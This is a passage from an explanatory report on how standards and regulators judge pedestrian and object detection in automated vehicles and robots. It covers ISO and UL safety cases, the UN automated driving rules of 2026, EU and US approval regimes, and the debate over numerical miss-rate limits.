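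The template lets developers reuse most of the argument after a software update. For a new detector, they need to replace only the miss rates at the bottom of the argument, and they can recalculate everything above them automatically.

### What each standard contributes

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a loose camera cable in the delivery van. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means that a driver can hardly prevent the harm). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that combines these ratings, in which the result depends only on their sum. A sum of 10 gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums are labelled QM, for "quality management",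 and require no special safety measures under this standard.

A runtime monitor can be part of an ISO 26262 safety argument. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes an argument in which the developer accepts that the network may fail without warning, but claims that a monitor will detect the failure and bring the vehicle to a safe state. This argument depends on how well the monitor works. When Yatbaz and colleagues tested one monitor, most of its alarms were false.

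ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, so the van's recall figure and weather test fall under it. As Borg and colleagues explain, developers first test the hazardous situations they know about, then search for unknown ones and add any they find to the list. They modify the system until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so tests with adversarial patches need a separate security argument.

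ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning in road vehicles. It adds guidance on datasets, safety requirements for learned components, and monitoring those components after release. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 to software that estimates a battery's charge, and notes that a system with complex sensors would also need ISO 21448.

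ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), sets no maximum error rate for a detector. Its introduction explains that AI applications are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Developers must instead construct a safety argument for each project. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the document for assuming that someone has already converted the vehicle's risk target into error rates for its components, which is not the case for Level 3 systems. Salay and colleagues' template addresses this step. By February 2026, ISO had marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

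UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for products that operate without human supervision. It lists topics that the case must address, such as risk analysis, testing and changes over the product's life. The standard sets neither pass/fail criteria nor an acceptable level of risk, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls the standard's requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. Philip Koopman, who helped write the standard, explains in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that "acceptably safe" means an acceptably low rate of losses, not zero.

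A company that follows all four documents must therefore still decide for itself how many missed pedestrians are too many. More guidance on what a good safety case looks like may be coming. CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US consumer safety agency, announced an April 2026 meeting where the UL 4600 committee would discuss proposals, including an annex with an example safety case.

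### Harm from components rated as harmless

Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip maker Qualcomm, argue that it is a mistake to assume a component labelled QM cannot hurt anyone, especially if the component is perception software. Their example is a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. While the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, the software wrongly places it on the motorway and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

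Under ISO 26262, the hazard's severity, exposure and controllability ratings are each 2, which adds up to 6, so it is classed as QM (quality management). Under ISO 21448, the developer must still assess the remaining risk because severity and controllability are both above zero. A developer who applied only ISO 26262 would stop too early. The example is an analysis on paper, not a record of real crashes, but the conclusion follows from the rating rules. It is also relevant to driver assistance in general, where low ratings often depend on the driver noticing the error and intervening.

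The paper then derives sample requirements for the software, including no more than one false classification in ten hours of driving, or one per 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. The sample risk target is one undesired event per million kilometres, so this requirement is strict enough only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications leads to such an event. The paper does not calculate this proportion, but it recommends tightening the requirements if tests show that the risk is too high.

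### Covering combinations of conditions

A safety case also has to show that the tests covered the conditions in which the detector will operate. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose a systematic way to do this for degraded cameras. They list 22 factors in five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, environment and interactions with the rest of the vehicle. Each factor has two or three states. For example, a lens can have no significant scratches, minor ones or severe ones.

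Listing every combination within a group produces a grid. The five grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, or 252 in total. Each row becomes part of a requirement, for example that the detector must correctly locate pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away with a scratched lens and a misplaced camera. Untested conditions are easy to find because their rows have no test results.

The grids do not combine factors from different groups, such as a scratched lens and low light. Including all such combinations would give about 81 million rows. Supporting a claim that the miss rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 pedestrians without a miss for each row, so the 252 rows would already need 756,000 pedestrians. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most important rows to future work. Their paper presents a method and does not test any detectors.

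Testers often reduce the number of scenarios by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. Borg and colleagues used this approach to reduce 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios for SMIRK to 25. The 25 scenarios cannot include every pair, however, because the six types of pedestrian and five crossing angles alone form 30 pairs. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. Only one scenario had a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and it ended in a collision because the two started too close together.

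### Sensors that protect people from robots

Robots that work near people need sensors that stop them in time. IEC TS 61496-4-2, from IEC (2022), the international standards body for electrical equipment, covers cameras that detect a person who blocks part of a reference pattern. IEC TS 61496-4-3, also from IEC (2022), covers stereo cameras, which can measure the distance to an object. Neither method depends on recognising what a person looks like.

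A broader specification, IEC TS 62998-1, covers sensors that distinguish people from other objects. BSI's *Safety of machinery safety related sensors used for the protection of persons* notes that such sensors may also have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands in public places. The sensors' performance classes follow existing safety standards such as ISO 13849 and IEC 61508, which set limits on dangerous failures per hour. Performance level d in ISO 13849, a common requirement for functions that stop a robot, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

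The table compares these limits with detector error rates. The third and fourth rows assume that the robot meets ten people an hour.

| Requirement or detector | Dangerous failures or misses per hour |
|---|---|
| ISO 13849, performance level e | less than 0.0000001 |
| ISO 13849, performance level d | less than 0.000001 |
| Detector that misses one person in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Detector that finds 95% of people, the pass mark in ARRNet's farm-robot test | 0.5 |
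| Lidar detector tested by Oboril and colleagues (severe misses) | about 2 |

Even the detector that misses one person in 1,000 is 10,000 times above the limit for level d, which would allow it to miss no more than one person in ten million. The comparison is not exact, because the limits in ISO 13849 apply to equipment failures, and a working camera that overlooks someone in dark clothes has not failed in that sense. A camera system could therefore meet the limit and still miss people regularly.

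IEC TS 62998-1 partly closes this gap by defining indoor and outdoor environmental influences that affect a sensor's ability to detect people, along with tests for them. It does not cover "proven in use" arguments, in which a manufacturer relies on a component's past record (IEC, 2019). The gap between the limits and the performance of real detectors helps explain why the litter-collecting robot in Munich relied on a certified bumper rather than its camera for safety.

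### The danger of a merely persuasive case

Critics of safety cases object that the developer writes the argument, selects the evidence and has a product to sell. The wording of the standards does little to reassure them, since UL Standards & Engagement's definition requires a "compelling" claim and ISO says ISO/PAS 8800 helps developers construct a "convincing" one. The best-known example of a failed safety case is that of a British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe.

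Supporters reply that a good safety case exposes its own weaknesses. Salay and colleagues cite work by Bloomfield and others that makes the search for defeaters, or reasons the argument might be wrong, a central part of the case. Their own template also limits the room for persuasion by using mathematics for every step except the evidence at the bottom. This helps, but a formal calculation can also make a weak assumption look rigorous. Someone who reads only the final figure of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ will not see that it assumes misses are independent.

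Independent assessment is another safeguard, and UL Standards & Engagement says that both the company and outsiders assess conformity with UL 4600. But engineers from a company that had not developed SMIRK's model led its verification and still passed a system that often missed the road worker. Publication may be a stronger safeguard, because outsiders can find the problem in SMIRK's published results, though commercial developers rarely publish that much detail.

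A developer can also state in advance which observations would invalidate the safety case once the product is in use. ISO/PAS 8800 includes periodic re-evaluation of the argument during operation, but this works best if the developer cannot explain away each new failure. For its school-bus fix in November 2025, for example, Waymo could have committed to reopening the argument after one more violation.

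## What approval authorities ask about perception

A safety case protects the public only if someone who can reject it examines it. In Europe and Japan, a government authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator investigates later if it suspects a defect. Authorities also use fixed performance tests, in which a vehicle must complete a specific task, such as stopping for a dummy, under stated conditions. The table compares what an authority learns about recognition from each approach.

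| Way of judging | What the authority sees about recognition | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | The manufacturer's safety case, with the detection results it relies on, and a few check tests | Mostly the manufacturer, while the authority or its technical service runs or watches the check tests |
| Self-certification with later investigation | Normally nothing before sale, then crash reports and answers to the regulator's questions | The manufacturer |
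| Fixed performance test | Whether the vehicle stopped in time, but not what its detector reported | The manufacturer, with spot checks by the authority |

### The UN rules voted in June 2026

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems (ADS). It passed nearly the same technical requirements twice because its member countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that such a regulation binds the countries that apply it, and that these countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and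 each country decides whether to turn it into domestic law.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027.

Countries recognise one another's approvals, so one authority's opinion of a detector can decide where a car may be sold across much of the world. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that merely accept another country's approval. The British representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval.

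*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Sidley, quotes the main requirement on recognition from the January 2026 draft of the GTR: the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events" that matter for the driving task. According to Sidley, the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and prescribes no particular technology. A car with only cameras must therefore meet the same requirement as one with lidar and radar.

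The word "relevant" has a similar purpose to the danger weights that some researchers use instead of average precision. Missing a parked car far behind the vehicle would not breach the requirement, while missing a child in its path would. Taken literally, the requirement allows no relevant misses, which no detector can achieve. The draft tolerates some misses through a broader principle, that the system must be free from "unreasonable risk", and the manufacturer has to argue in its safety case that the remaining misses are rare enough to satisfy it. The safety case may well include a maximum miss rate, which the regulation itself does not set.

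### How authorities check the manufacturer's evidence

Under Regulation 185, an approval authority reviews the safety case. Under the GTR, the country can choose another assessor to do this. The manufacturer must also arrange an independent review. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States, points out that the draft GTR does not say whether this reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants manufacturers to be allowed to use reviewers from a separate part of their own organisation.

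The rules also require an audited safety management system, which concerns the company more than the car. UN News (2026) reports that it must cover the driving system's full life cycle. An auditor could check, for example, that the company has a procedure for correcting wrong labels and retesting the detector after each update. These audits matter because many failures begin with poor supervision, as at Uber, but a company can follow every procedure and still produce a detector that misses too many pedestrians. The Alliance similarly argues that rules about processes do not establish a minimum level of safety.

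According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary of UN work on artificial intelligence in vehicles, a retrained model counts as a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and have assessed again. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI Management System" that would cover training data, model development and monitoring. One aim, according to GlobalAutoRegs, is to avoid re-approving model updates. That would save a great deal of work, but the authority would rely on the manufacturer's procedures to detect when a new version recognises cyclists less well than the old one.

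Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence if they show that it is credible. For perception, simulated images must not only look realistic but also cause the detector to fail in roughly the same cases as real ones. In the comparison described earlier, models' scores in artificial fog were a poor guide to their scores in real fog. A manufacturer that used similar fog in its simulator would have weak evidence about foggy roads, even after millions of simulated kilometres. The Alliance complains that the draft GTR asks about the qualifications of individual simulation staff, and would prefer assessors to concentrate on whether the simulation's results are reliable. For recognition, checking the results would be more useful.

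Authorities can run confirmatory tests, although the draft GTR leaves this to each country. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs suggests choosing the scenarios from the system's operational design domain (ODD) and its safety case, and allows virtual tests. A single failure can expose a false claim, for example if the safety case states that the car stops for a child in the rain and it hits the dummy on the first run. A few successful runs are much weaker evidence that a claim is true, as with any short track test.

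A proposed clarification in the same guidance would require a root-cause analysis if a car collides with something during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests. If the system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would have to show, before approval, that it had dealt with the cause.

### What the authority learns after approval

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report problems. In the draft GTR, the thresholds for the most serious reports include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. If a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian who then jumps out of the way unhurt, the incident meets neither threshold. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to make clear that manufacturers must also report systematic or repeated departures from the driving requirements. These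 could include repeated failures to detect people or objects, but a manufacturer can only report the failures it notices.

The European Commission has studied warning signs that might reveal such problems before a crash. In a presentation from October 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it reported testing simple measures on SHRP2, a collection of recorded American driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.88, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

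These results come from recordings of human drivers. An automated car would normally calculate such distances from its own object list, so if its detector misses a pedestrian, it will not record a near miss with that pedestrian. To count these near misses, the company would need to check its recordings with a second detector or human reviewers.

The same difficulty affects the data recorder that the rules require. In February 2026, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed changes to the recorder provisions on "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). A list of detected objects helps investigators see whether a car recognised a person but responded badly, as Waymo says its cars did with school buses. If the person is missing from the list, investigators also need the camera images to tell whether the person was out of view or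 the detector missed them.

### The competent and careful human driver

The UN rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than the average driver's, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the phrase is a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and assessors would not presume that any one method is better.

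One method compares the system with a simulated attentive driver, scenario by scenario. Suppose the simulated driver needs 1.5 seconds to start braking after seeing a pedestrian and the software needs 0.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, the software could detect the pedestrian 14 metres later than the driver and still start braking at the same point. Faster reactions can therefore compensate for poorer vision, which is reasonable as long as the detector eventually finds the pedestrian.

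The method is weaker when the detector never finds the pedestrian. If it misses one pedestrian in 10,000 throughout the vehicle's approach, it has a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 different scenarios without a miss. A comparison of crash rates would include such failures, but it needs far more driving than a manufacturer can do before approval. The guidance would let manufacturers combine methods, and they probably need to do so for perception, because neither method covers both ordinary situations and rare misses.

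The guidance might also arrive after the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for its possible adoption, about two months after Regulation 185 could take effect. In September 2026, the United Kingdom submitted a paper pointing out that some of the regulation's requirements have no instructions for assessing them. Until countries settle these questions, two authorities could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same detector.

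### What the EU already requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and for cars that park themselves. It gives "false/missed detection" as an example of a limitation that can make a vehicle unsafe even when nothing has malfunctioned. The manufacturer must describe the vehicle's sensors and the system's basic performance in detecting objects. It must also submit acceptance criteria and show that the vehicle meets them.

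The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. A vehicle can meet this standard even if its detector is weak with one group. Suppose human-driven shuttles would injure 100 people, five of them wheelchair users, while automated shuttles would injure 50, ten of them wheelchair users. The overall risk would halve, so it would not be unreasonable under this definition, although the risk to wheelchair users would double. An authority would have to ask for separate results for each group to discover this.

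The EU initially limited approvals of such vehicles to small series, with no more than 1,500 registrations of a type per year. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allowed approvals for unlimited numbers for automated parking at up to 30 km/h. It also added unusually specific detection tests. The manufacturer names the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object around the parked car, which must not set off. They also place it at up to eight points along the car's route, including behind a curve and at the top and bottom of ramps, and the car must stop each time. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing.

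These positions are well chosen, because a slope or a curve can take a small object out of a sensor's view. But the manufacturer chooses the object, which weakens the test. If it chooses a standing child one metre tall, the basic tests would not show whether the car detects a toddler sitting on the ground. The regulation separately requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in its path, and the authority can demand extra tests, so it could add one for a sitting toddler. If the positions are equally difficult, success in all eight would still be compatible with a failure rate of 31 per cent.

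### Driver assistance and Tesla's route into Europe

Driver assistance systems fall under a separate regulation, UN Regulation No. 171. According to its text on EUR-Lex, these systems "only assist the driver but never replace the driver", who remains responsible for control of the vehicle. The authority therefore judges the detector and the driver together. A miss rate that would be unacceptable in a driverless car can be acceptable if the driver has a realistic chance of correcting the errors.

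The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) disputes that drivers have such a chance. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* objects to newer rules that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, arguing that people pay less attention as a system improves, yet remain legally responsible for everything the car does. If that is right, a better detector doesn't necessarily make driving safer. For example, if a detector misses half as many objects but drivers catch only 80 per cent of the misses instead of 95, the number of uncaught misses doubles.

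Tesla's camera-only system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), reached Europe as driver assistance, not as an ADS. Tesla applied to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. For functions that Regulation 171 did not cover, it used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, Regulation 2018/858. That article lets a national authority provisionally approve new technology if test results show at least an equivalent level of safety. The approval is at first valid only in that country, but other member states can accept it.

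Neither part of this route requires a second type of sensor. The approval therefore shows that an authority accepted the system with a supervising driver. It does not establish whether cameras alone are enough for a driverless car, and it leaves open the American investigators' questions about glare, fog and dust.

### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires authorisation before a vehicle may drive itself. It uses "careful and competent human drivers" as the benchmark and requires road safety in Great Britain to be better with authorised vehicles than without them. The government can check the second condition against crash statistics once enough of these vehicles are on the road, but the comparison with a careful driver depends more on the manufacturer's argument. The act leaves the details to a statement of safety principles and further regulations, and the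 government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

China approves vehicles before sale and tends to specify tests in more detail. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, its representative said at the UN meeting in January 2026 that the national regulation on automated driving was based on the draft GTR, with "additional and more detailed provisions". In December 2025, the industry ministry gave the country's first conditional approvals to two Level 3 cars, for particular roads in Beijing and Chongqing and at limited speeds. Such limits make the evidence about recognition easier to judge, because it has to cover only the signs, traffic and lighting on those roads.

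### Self-certification in the United States

Carmakers in the United States do not need a government authority to approve a car's recognition software before they sell the car. NHTSA describes its safety standards as covering only "a relatively small part" of motor vehicles. Everything else falls under a general ban on unreasonable risks to safety, which NHTSA enforces through investigations and recalls. No federal safety standard covers automated driving, so a company can put a driverless car on the road without telling NHTSA how often its detector misses a pedestrian, although some states require a permit.

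Whether NHTSA examines a driverless car's object recognition before sale can depend on whether the car has a steering wheel and pedals. Some standards were written for cars with a human driver and controls, but Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi, is designed without a steering wheel or pedals. A manufacturer whose car does not meet the standards has to apply for an exemption, and NHTSA can ask about the driving software before it decides. A driverless car that keeps its steering wheel and meets the standards needs no exemption, even if its detector is worse.

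NHTSA can demand very detailed measurements after a car is on sale, as it did in its July 2026 letter to Tesla, sent after nine crashes. An approval authority could have asked for the same figures before the first car was sold. In a separate letter to developers of driverless cars, NHTSA called the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes "a functional insufficiency" and told them to fix it. It also called for meetings about solutions, which is a quick way to deal with a known weakness but does not establish how good detection has to be.

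The main American test of recognition is for emergency braking. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, as NHTSA issued it in 2024, requires new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and to brake for pedestrians at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). It includes tests with pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness. The standard originally gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. Manufacturers certify that their cars would pass, and NHTSA can buy cars to check this.

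Unlike the track tests described earlier, the standard also covers false alarms. A car has to drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard, so a manufacturer cannot pass by making its cars brake for everything. These two situations are only a small sample of what can cause phantom braking, but the standard is still the clearest example of a fixed requirement that involves perception. It tests the whole car's response, so it applies equally to cars that use cameras, radar or lidar.

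The GTR will not change American law by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start a domestic process and to give written notice if it cannot incorporate the rules. According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing, and is taking comments until July 2027.

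### Legal requirements for robots

A robot that works in a warehouse or a park falls under machinery law. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machines to work in a protected zone or to detect nearby people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could be at risk. Like the UN rules for cars, it does not limit the share of people the machine may miss. Manufacturers usually turn to technical standards for that limit, and they may rely on a certified bumper instead of a camera, as with the litter-collecting robot in Munich.

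An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this phrase covers a detector that stops learning before the robot is sold, so the manufacturer's reading could decide whether anyone outside the company examines the detector.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems, which can include safety components of machines, to declare in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. Buyers might still struggle to compare two robots if one supplier declares average precision and the other declares recall at five metres. Car rules do not require this declaration, and the act largely leaves cars to vehicle law. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the obligations for AI in regulated products until August 2028.

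### Should the law set a number?

Consumer groups and carmakers both criticise the human-driver benchmark as too vague. Consumer Reports (2026), an American non-profit that tests products, told NHTSA that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, 59 per cent strongly supported and 20 per cent somewhat supported a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect and respond to other road users as well as a human driver would.

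The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also wants measurable criteria based on scenarios, partly because American law requires safety standards to be objective. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment, so that safety cases do not become "unreviewed self-attestations", but the Alliance opposes review before sale. It claims that no country has the technical capacity to examine safety cases in the depth the GTR envisages. It gives no evidence for this, but the unfinished guidance suggests that authorities do have much to work out. If they lack the expertise, they also have reason to want a simple test they can run themselves.

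The best argument against a numerical threshold is that a single figure can be far too strict or far too lenient. In the delivery-van example, the detector could acceptably miss a pedestrian in 16 per cent of images if the misses were independent, but in only one image in 35 million if they tended to persist. A legal limit of 1 per cent per image would reject safe systems and accept dangerous ones. Regulators would also have to define a pedestrian and specify a maximum distance and weather conditions. A limit suited to a parking garage would make little sense on a motorway. AAMVA (2026), the association of American vehicle-licensing agencies, therefore supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

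Most of these objections are to a badly chosen unit of measurement. Authorities could instead set a minimum share of pedestrians that the system must recognise in time to stop, with separate results for night and rain. This would count a long miss as one failure and ignore harmless flickering in the detections. Authorities could keep the test recordings secret, so that manufacturers could not train on them, and replace them regularly. If a system recognised all of 3,000 different pedestrians in time, authorities could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 in conditions like those in the recordings.

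That result would be far from proof that a driverless car is safe. A car that needs to brake for two pedestrians an hour, and misses one in 1,000, would fail to brake for someone every 500 hours. The test would work more like the eyesight check for human drivers, who in Britain must read a number plate from 20 metres. Passing it does not show that someone drives well, but the check keeps people off the road who plainly cannot see well enough. An authority could also repeat a recorded test after every software update, which would be much quicker than reviewing the whole safety case again.

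A safety case is still needed to cover what such a test leaves out, including rare objects, sensor failures and the planner's response to a doubtful detection. Safety cases also raise a legal problem that test scores do not. The Alliance warns that lawyers in the United States could use a company's safety case against it in court, and asks for legal protection for internal safety analyses. Without that protection, a company may hesitate to write down the weaknesses that a good safety case should reveal, but too much protection might prevent injured people from ever learning that the company knew about them. The evidence therefore favours requiring both a minimum test score, measured by the authority, and a safety case that explains why the remaining errors are tolerable.

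A recognition score would be harder to apply to end-to-end driving models, because they may produce no object list to compare with the recordings. Japan raised the regulation of such systems at a UN working group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of its paper, Japan mentioned the difficulty of seeing why a model made a decision, reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of a crash. An authority could still set a numerical limit for cars that use these models, but it would have to measure how often the car brakes in time, on a track or in a simulator that responds to the car's actions.
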